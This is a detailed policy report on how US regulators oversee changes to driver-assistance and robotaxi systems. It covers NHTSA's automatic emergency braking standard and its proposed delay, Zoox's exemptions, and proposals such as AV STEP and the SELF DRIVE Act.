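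NHTSA announced that proposal on November 24, 2026, in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, the extension is not yet law, and manufacturers have to plan for 2029 until NHTSA issues a final rule. The proposal would move the deadline to September 1, 2031, for most manufacturers and to September 1, 2032, for small manufacturers and companies that finish or alter vehicles. It would also clarify how closely a test driver must hold the required speed and set procedures for checking that a car detects a malfunction and alerts the driver. The public can comment for 60 days after the notice appears in the Federal Register.

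NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency cited preliminary ratings tests in which model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The results support the claim that many current cars would fail, but they are weaker evidence that manufacturers could not have met the 2029 date, because manufacturers had no legal duty to build cars to this level in 2025 and little reason to do so years early.

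Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), opposed the extension. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quoted the group as calling it "an unnecessary delay". The group found it especially confusing that the same department was trying to speed up deployment of autonomous vehicles, which also use automatic braking.

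### Removing the radar again under FMVSS No. 127

Suppose FMVSS No. 127 has taken effect, and a manufacturer meets it with cameras and a forward radar. Halfway through the model year, the company removes the radar, as Tesla did in April 2021, and rewrites the software to rely on cameras alone. It still doesn't need NHTSA's permission, but it must certify that each car without radar meets the standard, and it needs a sound basis for doing so.

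Some of its old evidence would still be good. The warning must be 15 to 30 decibels louder than the background noise in the cabin, for example, and removing a radar doesn't change the loudspeaker. The old braking results are another matter, because they came from a car that could measure distance and closing speed by radar. The manufacturer would need new evidence that the camera-only car, with the software it will have when sold, can do the following:

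- avoid a vehicle ahead throughout the speed ranges, with and without help from the driver
- avoid adult and child pedestrians by day, and in the dark with either headlight setting
- cross the steel plate and pass the parked vehicles without braking too hard
- recognize a blocked camera and warn the driver

The manufacturer may use simulation and engineering analysis for some of this, but it would be unwise to rely on them without track tests. The hardest cases leave the software little time. For a test with a stopped vehicle, the controlled approach begins five seconds before the car would hit it. The starting distance is

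L₀ = 5.0 × (v_car − v_lead),

with both speeds in meters per second. At 50 mph (80 km/h, or 22.2 meters per second), the car is 111 meters away. If it can brake at 0.9 g, it needs about 28 meters to stop, so it has to be braking at full force when it is still about 1.3 seconds from the target. In practice the brakes take time to build up pressure, and the car must give its warning first. A camera system that recognizes the vehicle or judges its speed half a second later than the radar version did could use up the whole safety margin.

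The manufacturer also couldn't deliver cars with collision warning or automatic braking switched off and turn those features on by software update a few weeks later, as Tesla may have done in 2021. It would have to hold the cars until the software was ready or keep fitting the radar.

NHTSA might buy one of the cars and repeat the tests in which radar should have helped most. If the car touched the mannequin during a test in the dark with its low beams on, the agency would ask the manufacturer for the basis of its certification.

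The manufacturer might answer that the laboratory made a mistake. In the tests with a stopped vehicle, for instance, the car must stay within 1 mph of the chosen speed during the approach and within 0.3 meters of its path. A run outside those limits would be poor evidence of noncompliance, which is one reason the speed tolerances in the 2026 proposal matter to manufacturers.

If the failure were confirmed, the manufacturer would have to stop selling the affected cars and recall those already on the road, even if no customer had crashed and the company had tested carefully. It could fix the problem with a software update if the cameras had captured enough information for the car to stop in time. Otherwise, it might need to install different cameras or put a radar back.

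A car that passes every test might still perform worse without its radar in conditions that the standard leaves out. NHTSA doesn't test in rain, fog or smoke, or when the car is heading almost directly toward or away from a low sun. These conditions include many that the agency is investigating in crashes involving Full Self-Driving. The standard requires a warning when something such as mud blocks a sensor, but it is less clear whether fog or glare would have to trigger one.

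Phantom braking could also continue. In the gentlest episodes in the complaints about Tesla, the car lost 10 mph over three seconds. That averages about 0.15 g, which would be within the limit even if it happened on the test track. For faults like these, NHTSA would still have to show that the car had a safety defect.

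## Exempted robotaxis: federal permission that can change with the vehicle

A company that wants to carry paying passengers in a vehicle that fails a federal standard must first get an exemption from NHTSA. Most of the companies now asking for one have built vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. An exemption is the only permission NHTSA gives in advance, and it can restrict what the company changes afterwards.

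Most robotaxis never go through the exemption process. Waymo has not needed a comparable exemption because its commercial fleet has conventional controls, Quartz reported. *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, says that most robotaxis and self-driving heavy trucks on American roads comply with every standard. Under NHTSA's rules, their makers can change sensors as freely as Tesla can.

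An exemption excuses a vehicle from particular requirements and does not certify the software that drives it. When NHTSA exempted a robotaxi made by Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, in July 2026, it wrote that no performance requirements exist for a system that replaces the human driver. The agency added that, when deciding on an exemption, it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance", according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). It considers, for example, whether a vehicle without a brake pedal can stop in as short a distance as a vehicle with one.

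NHTSA does look at the driving system, though. It must find that an exemption serves the public interest, and the law lets it attach whatever terms it considers appropriate. It can therefore bar a robotaxi from driving in heavy fog without defining how well its sensors must perform.

### Exemptions for sale and exemptions for research

A general exemption, under section 30113 of the U.S. Code and the regulations known as Part 555, lets a manufacturer sell noncompliant vehicles or use them commercially. In its notice of July 31, 2026, NHTSA lists four legal grounds:

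- The manufacturer has tried in good faith to comply, and compliance would cause it substantial economic hardship.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or evaluate a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or evaluate a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
- Compliance would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle whose overall safety at least equals that of nonexempt vehicles.

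Companies with automated driving systems usually rely on one or more of the last three grounds. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* explains that these grounds allow up to 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months, for up to two years. An exemption on the hardship ground, which is for manufacturers that build no more than 10,000 vehicles a year, can last three years. These periods limit when the manufacturer may build the vehicles, but each vehicle stays subject to the terms of the grant for the rest of its life.

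NHTSA must announce an application for a general exemption, take public comments and publish the reasons for its decision. The agency can later end or modify the exemption if it no longer serves the public interest or if the applicant supplied misleading information. Anyone may petition the agency to do so.

A special exemption under section 30114(a) covers research, investigations, demonstrations, training, racing, shows and displays. NHTSA usually exchanges questions and answers with the applicant, then sends a letter with its decision and conditions. From 2016 through 2025, it exempted more than 460 imported vehicles with automated driving systems for over 360 projects in 31 states.

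Until April 24, 2025, NHTSA gave special exemptions only to imported vehicles, because it had written its regulations for imports. A company that built prototypes abroad could therefore get them onto American roads more easily than one that built them in the United States. NHTSA then began accepting applications for American-built vehicles, reasoning that the statute does not restrict exemptions by where a vehicle is built.

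### Why NHTSA gave up fixed terms

Nuro received the first general exemption for an autonomous vehicle in 2020. TechYes (2024) reported that its R2 delivery vehicle has no traditional controls and is too small for a human operator. General Motors asked for a similar exemption for its Origin robotaxi in 2022. Sidley counts the Zoox exemption of 2026 as the second for an autonomous vehicle, so General Motors never received one.

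When NHTSA granted Nuro's exemption, it rarely attached terms to general exemptions. NHTSA says that when it did, it wrote a single set that applied for the life of the vehicles. The agency announced a different method in a letter from its chief counsel on June 13, 2025. NHTSA (2025) explained that fixed terms did not suit a technology that keeps changing, and that trying to write them had prolonged its reviews. It expected to decide most applications "within months rather than years" under the new method.

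The 2026 notice also gives a safety reason. A service may begin with a few slow vehicles in one neighborhood and later use the same vehicles on faster roads across a city. Terms written for the first stage can't account for what the vehicles do in the second, or for a hazard nobody noticed at the start.

NHTSA now splits the permission into a published grant and a separate operational authorization. The grant contains a permanent term that places the vehicles under continuing oversight, and the authorization contains the detailed conditions for the system as it currently works. NHTSA issues the first authorization with the grant, so the company can begin commercial service at once, subject to any state and local permits. To change where it operates, what the vehicles can do or one of the existing terms, the company asks for a modified authorization. NHTSA can also revise the conditions when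 a safety problem appears.

The argument for speed is convincing, because under the old approach NHTSA had to predict several years of software development before it could grant anything. The drawback is that some important decisions now come after the public has commented. People can comment on an application and suggest terms, but NHTSA's guidance doesn't provide for comments on each later authorization. The agency discusses the conditions with the applicant before issuing an authorization, then places it in a public docket.

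The same guidance suggests that applicants describe the types and positions of their sensors and the near and far limits of their coverage, and explain how they will update hardware and software and what they will check before each update. None of this is compulsory, but an applicant that leaves it out can expect more questions. An applicant for renewal should describe every hardware or software change since the last grant, so NHTSA would learn of a different sensor set then, if it had not already. If a company submits a complete renewal application at least 60 days before its exemption ends, the exemption continues until the agency decides.

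NHTSA published the guidance as an interim version in July 2026 and asked for comments within 30 days.

### Zoox certifies a vehicle without a brake pedal

Zoox first tried to do without an exemption. Its robotaxi can travel in either direction and carries up to four people, who sit facing each other. In July 2022 Zoox announced that it had certified that the vehicle met all the federal standards, according to *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis*. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the certification in March 2023.

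Zoox had said that it based the certificate on physical tests, computer simulations and engineering analyses. NHTSA quoted this statement in a special order, a formal demand for information, that required Zoox to explain the basis for certifying the vehicle. Under NHTSA's 2020 position on test procedures, the company could choose its evidence, but no simulation could show that a vehicle without a brake pedal met a requirement to have one.

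The inquiry could lead to a recall just as Zoox was about to launch commercial services around Las Vegas and San Francisco, according to Understanding AI's *Amazon's self-driving unit just hit a major setback*. Zoox still defended its certificate in its June 2025 *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114*, while acknowledging that NHTSA disagreed.

NHTSA granted the request on August 4, 2025, and told Zoox to cover or remove any statement that the vehicles met all the standards. It then closed the inquiry, explaining that every Zoox robotaxi still on public roads had an exemption and that the company had withdrawn the few older vehicles without one.

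If NHTSA had accepted Zoox's certificate, the company could have replaced the sensors and rewritten the software without asking the agency. With an exemption, it had to follow conditions, which left it much less free to change its vehicles.

### What Zoox had to ask about

The 2025 letter sets 28 conditions. NHTSA (2025) limited the permission to listed vehicles on listed roads in Foster City and San Francisco, California, and in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. Zoox had to ask again before operating any additional exempted vehicle, even one of the same model.

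Condition 14 comes closest to a federal re-approval rule. Zoox needed NHTSA's permission before operating the vehicles in any way that departed from its application or the letter. NHTSA told the company to interpret "a change in operation" broadly, to include any change in routes, operating conditions or the vehicles' capabilities. It also asked for at least 45 days to respond to each request.

Condition 15 set a looser rule for new software. Zoox could use the version named in the letter or any later one with "at least the same level of ADS functionality", so an ordinary update needed no consent. Zoox would have been the first to judge whether a new version met this test. The wording leaves unclear whether a version would pass if it kept every function of the old one but performed one of them slightly worse.

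The published conditions do not mention removing or replacing a sensor. If Zoox had removed a lidar and the robotaxi could no longer detect objects as far away at night, its capabilities would have changed, and Zoox would have needed permission. Swapping a camera for an equivalent part probably would not have changed its capabilities. Zoox's application might also have described the sensors so specifically that any replacement would depart from it, but NHTSA withheld the letter's appendices and some operating conditions as confidential business information.

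The letter also helped NHTSA see the effects of a change. Zoox had to report crashes and injuries within one business day. Each month it had to list events such as hard braking, system failures and unplanned help from remote staff, with the software version for each. If hard braking had increased after an update, the agency could have seen which version was responsible.

NHTSA barred Zoox in advance from operating in heavy fog, haze, smoke or heavy rain, or in winds above 25 mph. Full Self-Driving needs no exemption, so NHTSA set no such limits on it. Since October 2024, the agency has been investigating whether the software's handling of poor visibility is a defect.

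### The commercial exemption of July 2026

Zoox applied for a general exemption on August 22, 2025, less than three weeks after the demonstration letter. NHTSA's *Zoox* (2026), the notice that opened the application to public comment in March, shows that the company relied on the fourth ground, equal overall safety. Zoox asked to be excused from parts of eight standards, which cover defrosting, windshield wiping, lamps and reflectors, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, window glass and crash protection. Several of these requirements have no purpose in the robotaxi. For example, the rear-view standard requires an image for the driver, and the robotaxi has no driver.

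NHTSA announced the grant on July 30, 2026, just over 11 months after the application. The exemption runs from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028, and the agency will issue operational authorizations that "may update and expand" as the driving system matures (NHTSA, 2026). *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes the first conditions, and the table compares them with those in the demonstration letter.

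| | Demonstration exemption, 2025 | Commercial exemption, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | Prohibited | Allowed, subject to state and local approval |
| Vehicles | Those listed in the letter, with no more than 50 operating at once at first | Up to 2,500 a year |
| Period | One year of operation | Two years of production, with terms that last for each vehicle's life |
| New software or hardware | Later software allowed if its functionality is at least equal | Zoox must disclose milestone releases |
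| New capabilities or operating areas | Zoox needs permission first | Zoox can request a modified authorization |

According to Baker Donelson, if Zoox replaces a sensor and the robotaxi continues to operate within its authorization, Zoox must notify NHTSA of the release but not ask permission. The firm doesn't explain what makes a release a milestone, or how far in advance Zoox must notify the agency. If the new sensor would let the robotaxi drive in weather that the authorization rules out, Zoox must obtain a modified authorization before using it in that weather.

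NHTSA can modify, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion. Zoox must also be able to take the whole fleet out of service on command if the agency identifies an imminent safety risk. That gives NHTSA a much faster remedy than ordering a recall. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Zoox must also have all its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of where its vehicles operate.

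The defect rules still apply to exempted vehicles. Weeks before the grant, Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis over a software fault, Quartz reported.

A rule change allowed Zoox to use that fleet commercially. Part 555 had covered only vehicles built after an exemption took effect. On the day of the grant, NHTSA amended it through an interim final rule that lets the agency extend an exemption to existing vehicles. A company can now build robotaxis while its application is pending, although it risks having vehicles it can't put into service. Zoox planned to begin charging fares in Las Vegas in August 2026, according to Just Auto.

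### Critics, supporters and Tesla's Cybercab

NHTSA says flexible terms improve oversight as well as speed up approval. Baker Donelson calls the Zoox exemption the strongest sign yet that federal regulation is moving from prescribed designs to demonstrated safety, and advises manufacturers to prepare for continuing supervision. Sidley welcomes the clearer instructions but says applications remain demanding, given how much material NHTSA expects. The Reason article *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) describes the grant as a promise that safety regulations will evolve with Zoox's technology. More exactly, the conditions on Zoox can evolve, while the federal standards change only when NHTSA amends them for everyone.

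Cathy Chase, the president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, thinks the agency is moving too fast. She told Axios that there seemed to be "a finger on the scale" in favor of mass deployment, and that there was no evidence yet that autonomous vehicles are safe. Her claim about the evidence is sweeping, but NHTSA's account of the exemption supports part of her concern. The finding of equal safety compares the vehicle with one that meets the standards, so it doesn't establish that the software drives as safely as a person. The operating conditions reduce the danger by limiting where and when the robotaxi drives. The reports should reveal some problems early, but many will describe events that have already put someone at risk.

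NHTSA can loosen an exemption's flexible terms as well as tighten them. A company has an incentive to request a larger operating area, and an administration that wants rapid deployment may be inclined to agree. The public docket at least lets outsiders see what NHTSA has changed.

Tesla may avoid these conditions. It has begun producing the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, and by August 2026 it had not applied for an exemption. Rob Grant, a former executive at the autonomous vehicle companies Cruise and Aurora, told Axios that the Zoox decision makes it easier for Tesla to self-certify the Cybercab, because NHTSA has now said on the record that the driving system's performance is not central to meeting the standards.

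Grant is right that no current standard would test the performance of the Cybercab's cameras. But NHTSA questioned whether Zoox's vehicle met the existing standards, and a better driving system would not have made up for its lack of a brake pedal. Tesla would face the same problem for as long as FMVSS No. 135 requires one.

NHTSA is revising all eight standards from which it exempted Zoox, and it expects that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it has finished, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Manufacturers could then certify robotaxis that lack pedals in the ordinary way. They would no longer need an operational authorization, so NHTSA could not use one to set conditions on new sensors or software. The performance standards that it plans for automated driving might partly replace those conditions.

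## Proposals to make manufacturers notify or ask before a change

NHTSA can set conditions on changes to an exempted robotaxi, but not on changes to cars that meet every standard. Since 2016, NHTSA and members of Congress have proposed several ways for the government to learn of changes earlier or have a say in them. None had become binding law by early December 2026, and most exclude Level 2 systems such as Full Self-Driving.

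### The safety assessment letter of 2016

NHTSA made its first detailed proposal in the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (September 2016). The agency planned to ask manufacturers for a safety assessment letter for each automated system, covering 15 areas that included cybersecurity, crash protection, test methods and the operational design domain (the roads, speeds and weather in which the system is supposed to work). For each area, the manufacturer would check a box to state that it met the guidance, did not meet it or considered it inapplicable, and a company official would sign next to the answer. A manufacturer could have submitted a complete letter without any test results, although NHTSA said it might ask for more.

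NHTSA wanted four months' notice before road tests of new features. Under a separate provision, it expected a new letter whenever a manufacturer made a "significant update" to an existing vehicle or system, which it defined as one that would result in a new safety evaluation for any of the 15 areas. The letter would describe the update and its expected effect on performance.

NHTSA gave three kinds of examples, and in each the change could be to hardware or software:

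- The system can now drive at different speeds, on different types of road, in new places, or in different weather or light.
- It can handle a different set of ordinary driving situations or impending crashes.
- It has a different way of reaching safety when something goes wrong, such as stopping outside the traffic lane.

None of these examples mentions a sensor. The policy's letter also covered Level 2 systems, but not in the three areas that the examples illustrate. When Tesla removed the radar in 2021, it temporarily limited Autosteer to 75 mph. This changed the speed range, but the policy would not have called for a new letter because the system was Level 2.

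NHTSA's guidance on system safety and test methods did apply to Level 2. On system safety, the agency told manufacturers to consider sensor failures and possible collisions when they analyzed hazards. A manufacturer that removed a radar would have had good reason to redo that analysis and repeat its tests, so the change would probably have counted as a significant update even though it added no capability.

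The definition depended on whether an update would lead to a new safety evaluation, so a company that reevaluated its system after every small change might have owed NHTSA more letters than a careless competitor. At a meeting that November, companies said that developers might change the hardware and software of test vehicles several times a day, and asked for a clearer definition of what would trigger a new letter, according to NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Public Meeting* (2016).

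The letter was voluntary, and NHTSA could not start collecting letters until it had completed a review under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the law that governs federal requests for information. NHTSA intended to make the letter mandatory later through a regulation. Even then, a manufacturer would have had to tell NHTSA about a significant update but would not have had to wait for an answer. The policy set no advance-notice period for updates.

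### The powers NHTSA considered

In the same policy, NHTSA described several powers it might use or seek from Congress, but said it was neither advocating nor opposing any of them. Two of them, approval before sale and rules for software changes after sale, would have affected changes directly.

Approval before sale would have reversed the American system for highly automated vehicles, those at Levels 3 to 5. Congress would have had to ban the manufacture and sale of such a vehicle until NHTSA had assessed and approved it, and establish a process for the assessment. NHTSA would have tested prototypes against the federal standards. It would also have evaluated aspects of the driving system that no standard covered, relying at first on "engineering judgment". NHTSA said it could set up a similar process for lower levels of automation, which would have included Level 2.

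NHTSA also outlined a hybrid system in which manufacturers would keep certifying their vehicles to the existing standards, and NHTSA, or an outside expert under its supervision, would approve only the features that no standard covered. Once NHTSA adopted a standard for one of those features, manufacturers could certify it themselves. The Transportation Department already used a mixed system for hazardous materials. Shippers certify most shipments themselves, but explosives need approval from both an independent party and the department.

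If a full approval system had covered Level 2 in 2021, Tesla probably could not have delivered Model 3s without radar until NHTSA had reviewed the new version. Under the hybrid, NHTSA would have reviewed lane centering, and also automatic braking because no standard yet covered it. Either way, much would have depended on whether the rules treated a different sensor set as a new system or as a minor variation on an approved one.

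NHTSA believed it already had enough legal authority to regulate the safety of software changes made after sale. It reasoned that an update could affect the basis for a car's original certification, and that the manufacturer would have to certify the new software, as equipment, if a standard applied to it. The agency thought it might need new rules for checking such updates, and suggested simulation as one way to assess their effects. It has not since required manufacturers to get approval for updates. If NHTSA was right about its authority, it could have written some rules for updates without a new law, but Congress would have had to pass one to require approval before sale.

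### What the 2017 policy dropped

NHTSA replaced the 2016 policy a year later with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. The new guidance covered only Levels 3 to 5, so it no longer applied when a company changed a Level 2 system. It also replaced the letter with a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment, which a company may publish to explain its approach to safety.

The guidance cut the 15 areas to 12 elements. In *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favors light regulation, welcomed the removal of privacy, registration and certification, and ethical considerations. It argued that privacy belonged to the Federal Trade Commission and registration and certification to the states, and that nobody agreed on an ethical framework for automated driving. Those are reasonable grounds for a shorter list, but they don't explain why NHTSA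 also stopped asking for a report when a system changed.

The 12 elements apply to software updates and replacement equipment, so a developer that follows the guidance should consider safety when it changes a sensor, but it doesn't have to report the result. NHTSA said that a company doesn't have to submit an assessment, that it can test or sell before writing one, and that the assessments "are not subject to Federal approval". On later changes, the agency wrote only that companies "will presumably wish to update these documents over time".

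NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index now links to disclosures from 26 companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Mercedes-Benz but not Tesla. NHTSA warns that inclusion is not an endorsement or approval.

### AV STEP: notice for small changes, consent for large ones

NHTSA came closest to a re-approval rule in a proposal its chief counsel signed on December 19, 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024), known as AV STEP, would have created a voluntary program for vehicles with an automated driving system. Companies could have enrolled vehicles that met every standard as well as vehicles that needed an exemption.

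An applicant would have needed a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. An independent assessor would have examined whether the evidence supported the argument and whether the company had a sound process for keeping the system safe as it changed. If NHTSA accepted the application, it would have set the terms in a Final Determination Letter. The agency stressed that acceptance would not be "an assurance of safety".

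Each letter would have set thresholds for which later changes the company had to report. Applicants would have proposed the thresholds, based on how much a change might alter what NHTSA or the assessor had reviewed. NHTSA wanted the thresholds to exclude routine changes and those the applicant had already anticipated in its application.

For a change above the threshold, the company would have had to describe the change, give its planned date and obtain an assessor's opinion on whether it would materially affect the earlier assessment of the safety case. The next step depended on that opinion:

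- If the effect was not material, the company would have notified NHTSA seven days in advance. It could then have gone ahead without approval, although NHTSA could have used the week to ask questions.
- If the effect was material, the company would have needed NHTSA's written approval first. The agency could have asked for a fuller update of the assessment.

A change that broke a term of the letter would also have required an amended letter. The company could have kept operating under the old terms while NHTSA considered the request for an amendment.

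Suppose a company in the program wanted to remove a lidar from its robotaxis. If its safety case relied on overlapping views from two lidars to detect pedestrians at night, the assessor should have judged the change to be material, and the robotaxis could not have carried passengers without that lidar until NHTSA agreed. If the lidar was a spare that the safety case did not rely on, seven days' notice might have been enough. A replacement with the same performance might not have crossed the threshold.

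Under the proposal, a company could have added a similar location by notifying NHTSA, but only if the vehicles there had the same equipment, purpose and operating conditions as those at an approved location. Starting in a new city with a different sensor set would have required an amendment. For exempted vehicles, a new model or model year would have required a new application.

The company would have chosen the assessor whose opinion decided whether it had to wait. NHTSA therefore proposed to bar assessors who had a financial interest in the applicant, and to bar fees that depended on the outcome. Applicants would also have had to disclose earlier assessments, including any they had cut short, so that NHTSA could see whether they had shopped around for a favorable one. These safeguards would have dealt with the obvious conflicts of interest, but assessors would still have had a reason to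 please companies that might hire them again.

NHTSA's description of the process for changes included no deadline for the agency to approve a material change and no faster route for an urgent repair. A company could have tried to exclude such repairs when it proposed its thresholds.

NHTSA limited the program to automated driving systems, partly because the companies that develop them still control most of the vehicles, while customers own most cars with driver assistance. Tesla could not have enrolled its Level 2 cars, because Level 2 systems are driver assistance.

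The AV STEP proposal appeared in the Federal Register on January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration. NHTSA withdrew it on June 25, 2026, according to the law firm Venable's newsletter, *The On-Ramp* (2026). In the withdrawal notice, NHTSA cited its own reevaluation, the public comments and "subsequent progress on other ADS initiatives". One of those initiatives is presumably the new exemption process, which doesn't cover robotaxis that comply with every standard. AV STEP would have covered them only if their operators had volunteered to take part.

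### A performance standard for automated driving

On March 10, 2026, NHTSA announced that it was starting work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. In its July notice on exemptions, the agency said it expects the work to lead to one or more new FMVSS, but it gave no date for a proposal.

Manufacturers would certify their own vehicles to a new FMVSS, as they will for automatic braking, and would not have to ask before changing a system. A robotaxi maker that switched to a different lidar would certify the later vehicles itself.

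The law requires an FMVSS to be objective, which is harder to achieve for driving in traffic than for braking on a test track. According to the 2016 policy, this requirement came to mean in the 1970s that a test must give identical results when repeated under identical conditions. NHTSA pointed out that if pedestrians on a test course always appeared in the same places at the same times, a manufacturer could program a car to slow down there without detecting anyone. It wanted to vary the course, and suggested that Congress confirm that it could.

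NHTSA has little established science to draw on. In its AV STEP proposal, the agency wrote that the data, methods and metrics needed for minimum standards "do not yet exist". It announced the new rulemaking less than 15 months later.

### The bills in Congress

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* on February 5. It would bar manufacturers from selling an automated driving system, or a vehicle equipped with one, without first developing a safety case. The safety case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It would also have to set out the hardware and software, including each capability of the "suite of sensors", the operating conditions, the hazard analysis and the criteria the manufacturer used to judge the system's performance.

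The manufacturer would keep the safety case and show it to NHTSA on request. Smart Cities Dive reported that an earlier draft would have required companies to submit it. The bill as introduced has no general submission requirement and no step for NHTSA to approve the case before sale.

The bill would require NHTSA to issue a standard by September 30, 2027, requiring a safety case for "each ADS version" that a manufacturer produces. The bill doesn't define that phrase, though its meaning would largely determine whether a change requires a new safety case. If a robotaxi with cameras and lidar lost its lidar, it would be hard to call it the same version, because the old safety case would describe a sensor the vehicle no longer has. It is less clear whether a software patch would create a new version. If every patch did, a company might have to complete a safety case every few days. If only major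 releases counted, a series of small patches could change the system a great deal without a new safety case. NHTSA might define the phrase when it writes the standard.

The bill would require manufacturers to report crash details, including the time, place and injuries, but not the version of the system. NHTSA would have to ask for the version separately if it suspected that a new sensor set or update was causing crashes.

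The bill applies only to SAE Levels 3 to 5, so a company that sold a supervised system would not need a safety case for it, even if a robotaxi that needed one later used the same sensors and much of the same software. If the bill passed, federal law would incorporate SAE's levels for the first time, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

Manufacturers broadly support the bill. In statements published by Capitol Releases, Honda praised the bill's single national standard, and Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, said it would provide "clear rules, strong safety standards" and certainty for companies that want to expand.

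A House subcommittee advanced the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 on February 10, Briceno reported for Fox News, but the bill then stalled. In May the full Energy and Commerce Committee approved a broader car safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, according to the committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026). That bill has no major provisions on autonomous vehicles. The committee had not reached bipartisan agreement on the SELF DRIVE Act, but its leaders said they would keep trying to include it in a large transportation bill, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026).

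Despite its title, that briefing describes a framework that only a committee had passed. The framework covers automated trucks and buses and is part of the large transportation bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved 62 to 2 on May 22. The Transportation Department would have two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that these vehicles perform at least as safely as ones with human drivers. This test is more demanding than the SELF DRIVE Act's absence of unreasonable risk because it uses human driving as a benchmark. Peters and colleagues mention no rule on when a change to the vehicle would require a new safety case, so the department might have to decide that in the standard.

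In July the committee's chairman, Sam Graves, said the House would not vote on the transportation bill until after its August recess, Ogozalek (2026) reported for E&E News. The bill was still pending in mid-November, when petitioners were urging Democrats to abandon it (Wilson, 2026). The Senate Commerce Committee was reportedly drafting its own legislation on automated cars and trucks. Any bill Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

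| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Safety case | After a material change | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment letter, 2016 | Replaced in 2017 | No, a signed checklist | New letter expected | Included, with fewer areas |
| Voluntary self-assessment, 2017 | Still available | No | The company decides whether to update it | Left out |
| AV STEP, 2025 | Withdrawn in June 2026 | Yes, with an independent assessment | NHTSA's written approval | Left out |
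| Performance standard for automated driving | In preparation | Not yet known | New vehicles must still meet the standard | Left out |
| SELF DRIVE Act | Passed a House subcommittee | Yes | New safety case if the change creates a new "ADS version" | Left out |
| BUILD America 250 Act | Passed a House committee | Yes, for automated trucks and buses | Apparently left to a future standard | Left out |

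### The argument over approval before sale

Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, wants federal regulators involved earlier. Brooks (2026) told a House hearing in January that the draft SELF DRIVE Act would let companies deploy vehicles commercially without notice to the public "or even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities".

The best argument for requiring manufacturers to notify NHTSA or get its approval before a change is that the agency often learns about dangerous changes from crashes. In the poor-visibility case, NHTSA would have known about Tesla's update to the detection system in advance if Tesla had been required to report it. By reviewing the update before release, NHTSA could also have learned whether Tesla had tested its cameras in glare and dust, and what it had found.

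Supporters can also point to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves complex, software-driven products such as autopilots before airlines use them. In 2016 NHTSA thought government approval might similarly make the public more willing to accept automated cars, and could even speed up their introduction. At that year's public meeting, consumer groups supported exploring the idea.

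Automakers at the meeting called aviation an imperfect analogy and said that self-certification could continue to work. The first point has some support from the FAA, which had told NHTSA that it deals with only a few manufacturers and rarely has to approve an entirely new airliner, while the car industry has many more manufacturers and introduces new models much more often. This is a strong objection to approving every version of every car, but a weaker one to the hybrid system or AV STEP, in which the government would examine only certain features or material changes.

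Opponents also warn that such rules would delay corrections. Tesla began correcting its faulty October 2021 update two days after releasing it. A seven-day notice period would have left drivers with the older software, or without automatic braking, for longer. A rule could avoid this by letting a manufacturer switch off a faulty function or return to approved software immediately, and justify the decision afterwards. New code is harder to exempt, because a rushed correction can introduce a new fault, and manufacturers would be tempted to describe ordinary updates as urgent.

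NHTSA's capacity may be the most serious practical obstacle. The agency said in 2016 that full approval would require a large increase in its resources, including many more people qualified to test and analyze automated vehicles. It was already struggling to hire them because private companies wanted them too. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that NHTSA routinely failed to complete even its defect investigations on time. Some commenters in 2016 supported approval only if the agency received enough money. According to NHTSA's summary of the meeting, commenters also warned that approval by an agency with limited resources could give people false confidence in the vehicles.

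Outside assessors could do much of the work, as they would have under AV STEP. NHTSA would still need enough experts of its own to recognize a poor assessment.

The lack of agreed tests is a separate problem that money alone would not solve quickly. NHTSA acknowledged in 2016 that without established measures, manufacturers would find it hard to predict what the agency would approve. Eight years later, in the AV STEP proposal, it wrote that available methods "cannot conclusively determine" whether an automated driving system is safe. An examiner comparing a robotaxi's old and new sensors could measure how far away each set detects a pedestrian, but there is no accepted formula for converting that distance into a crash rate.

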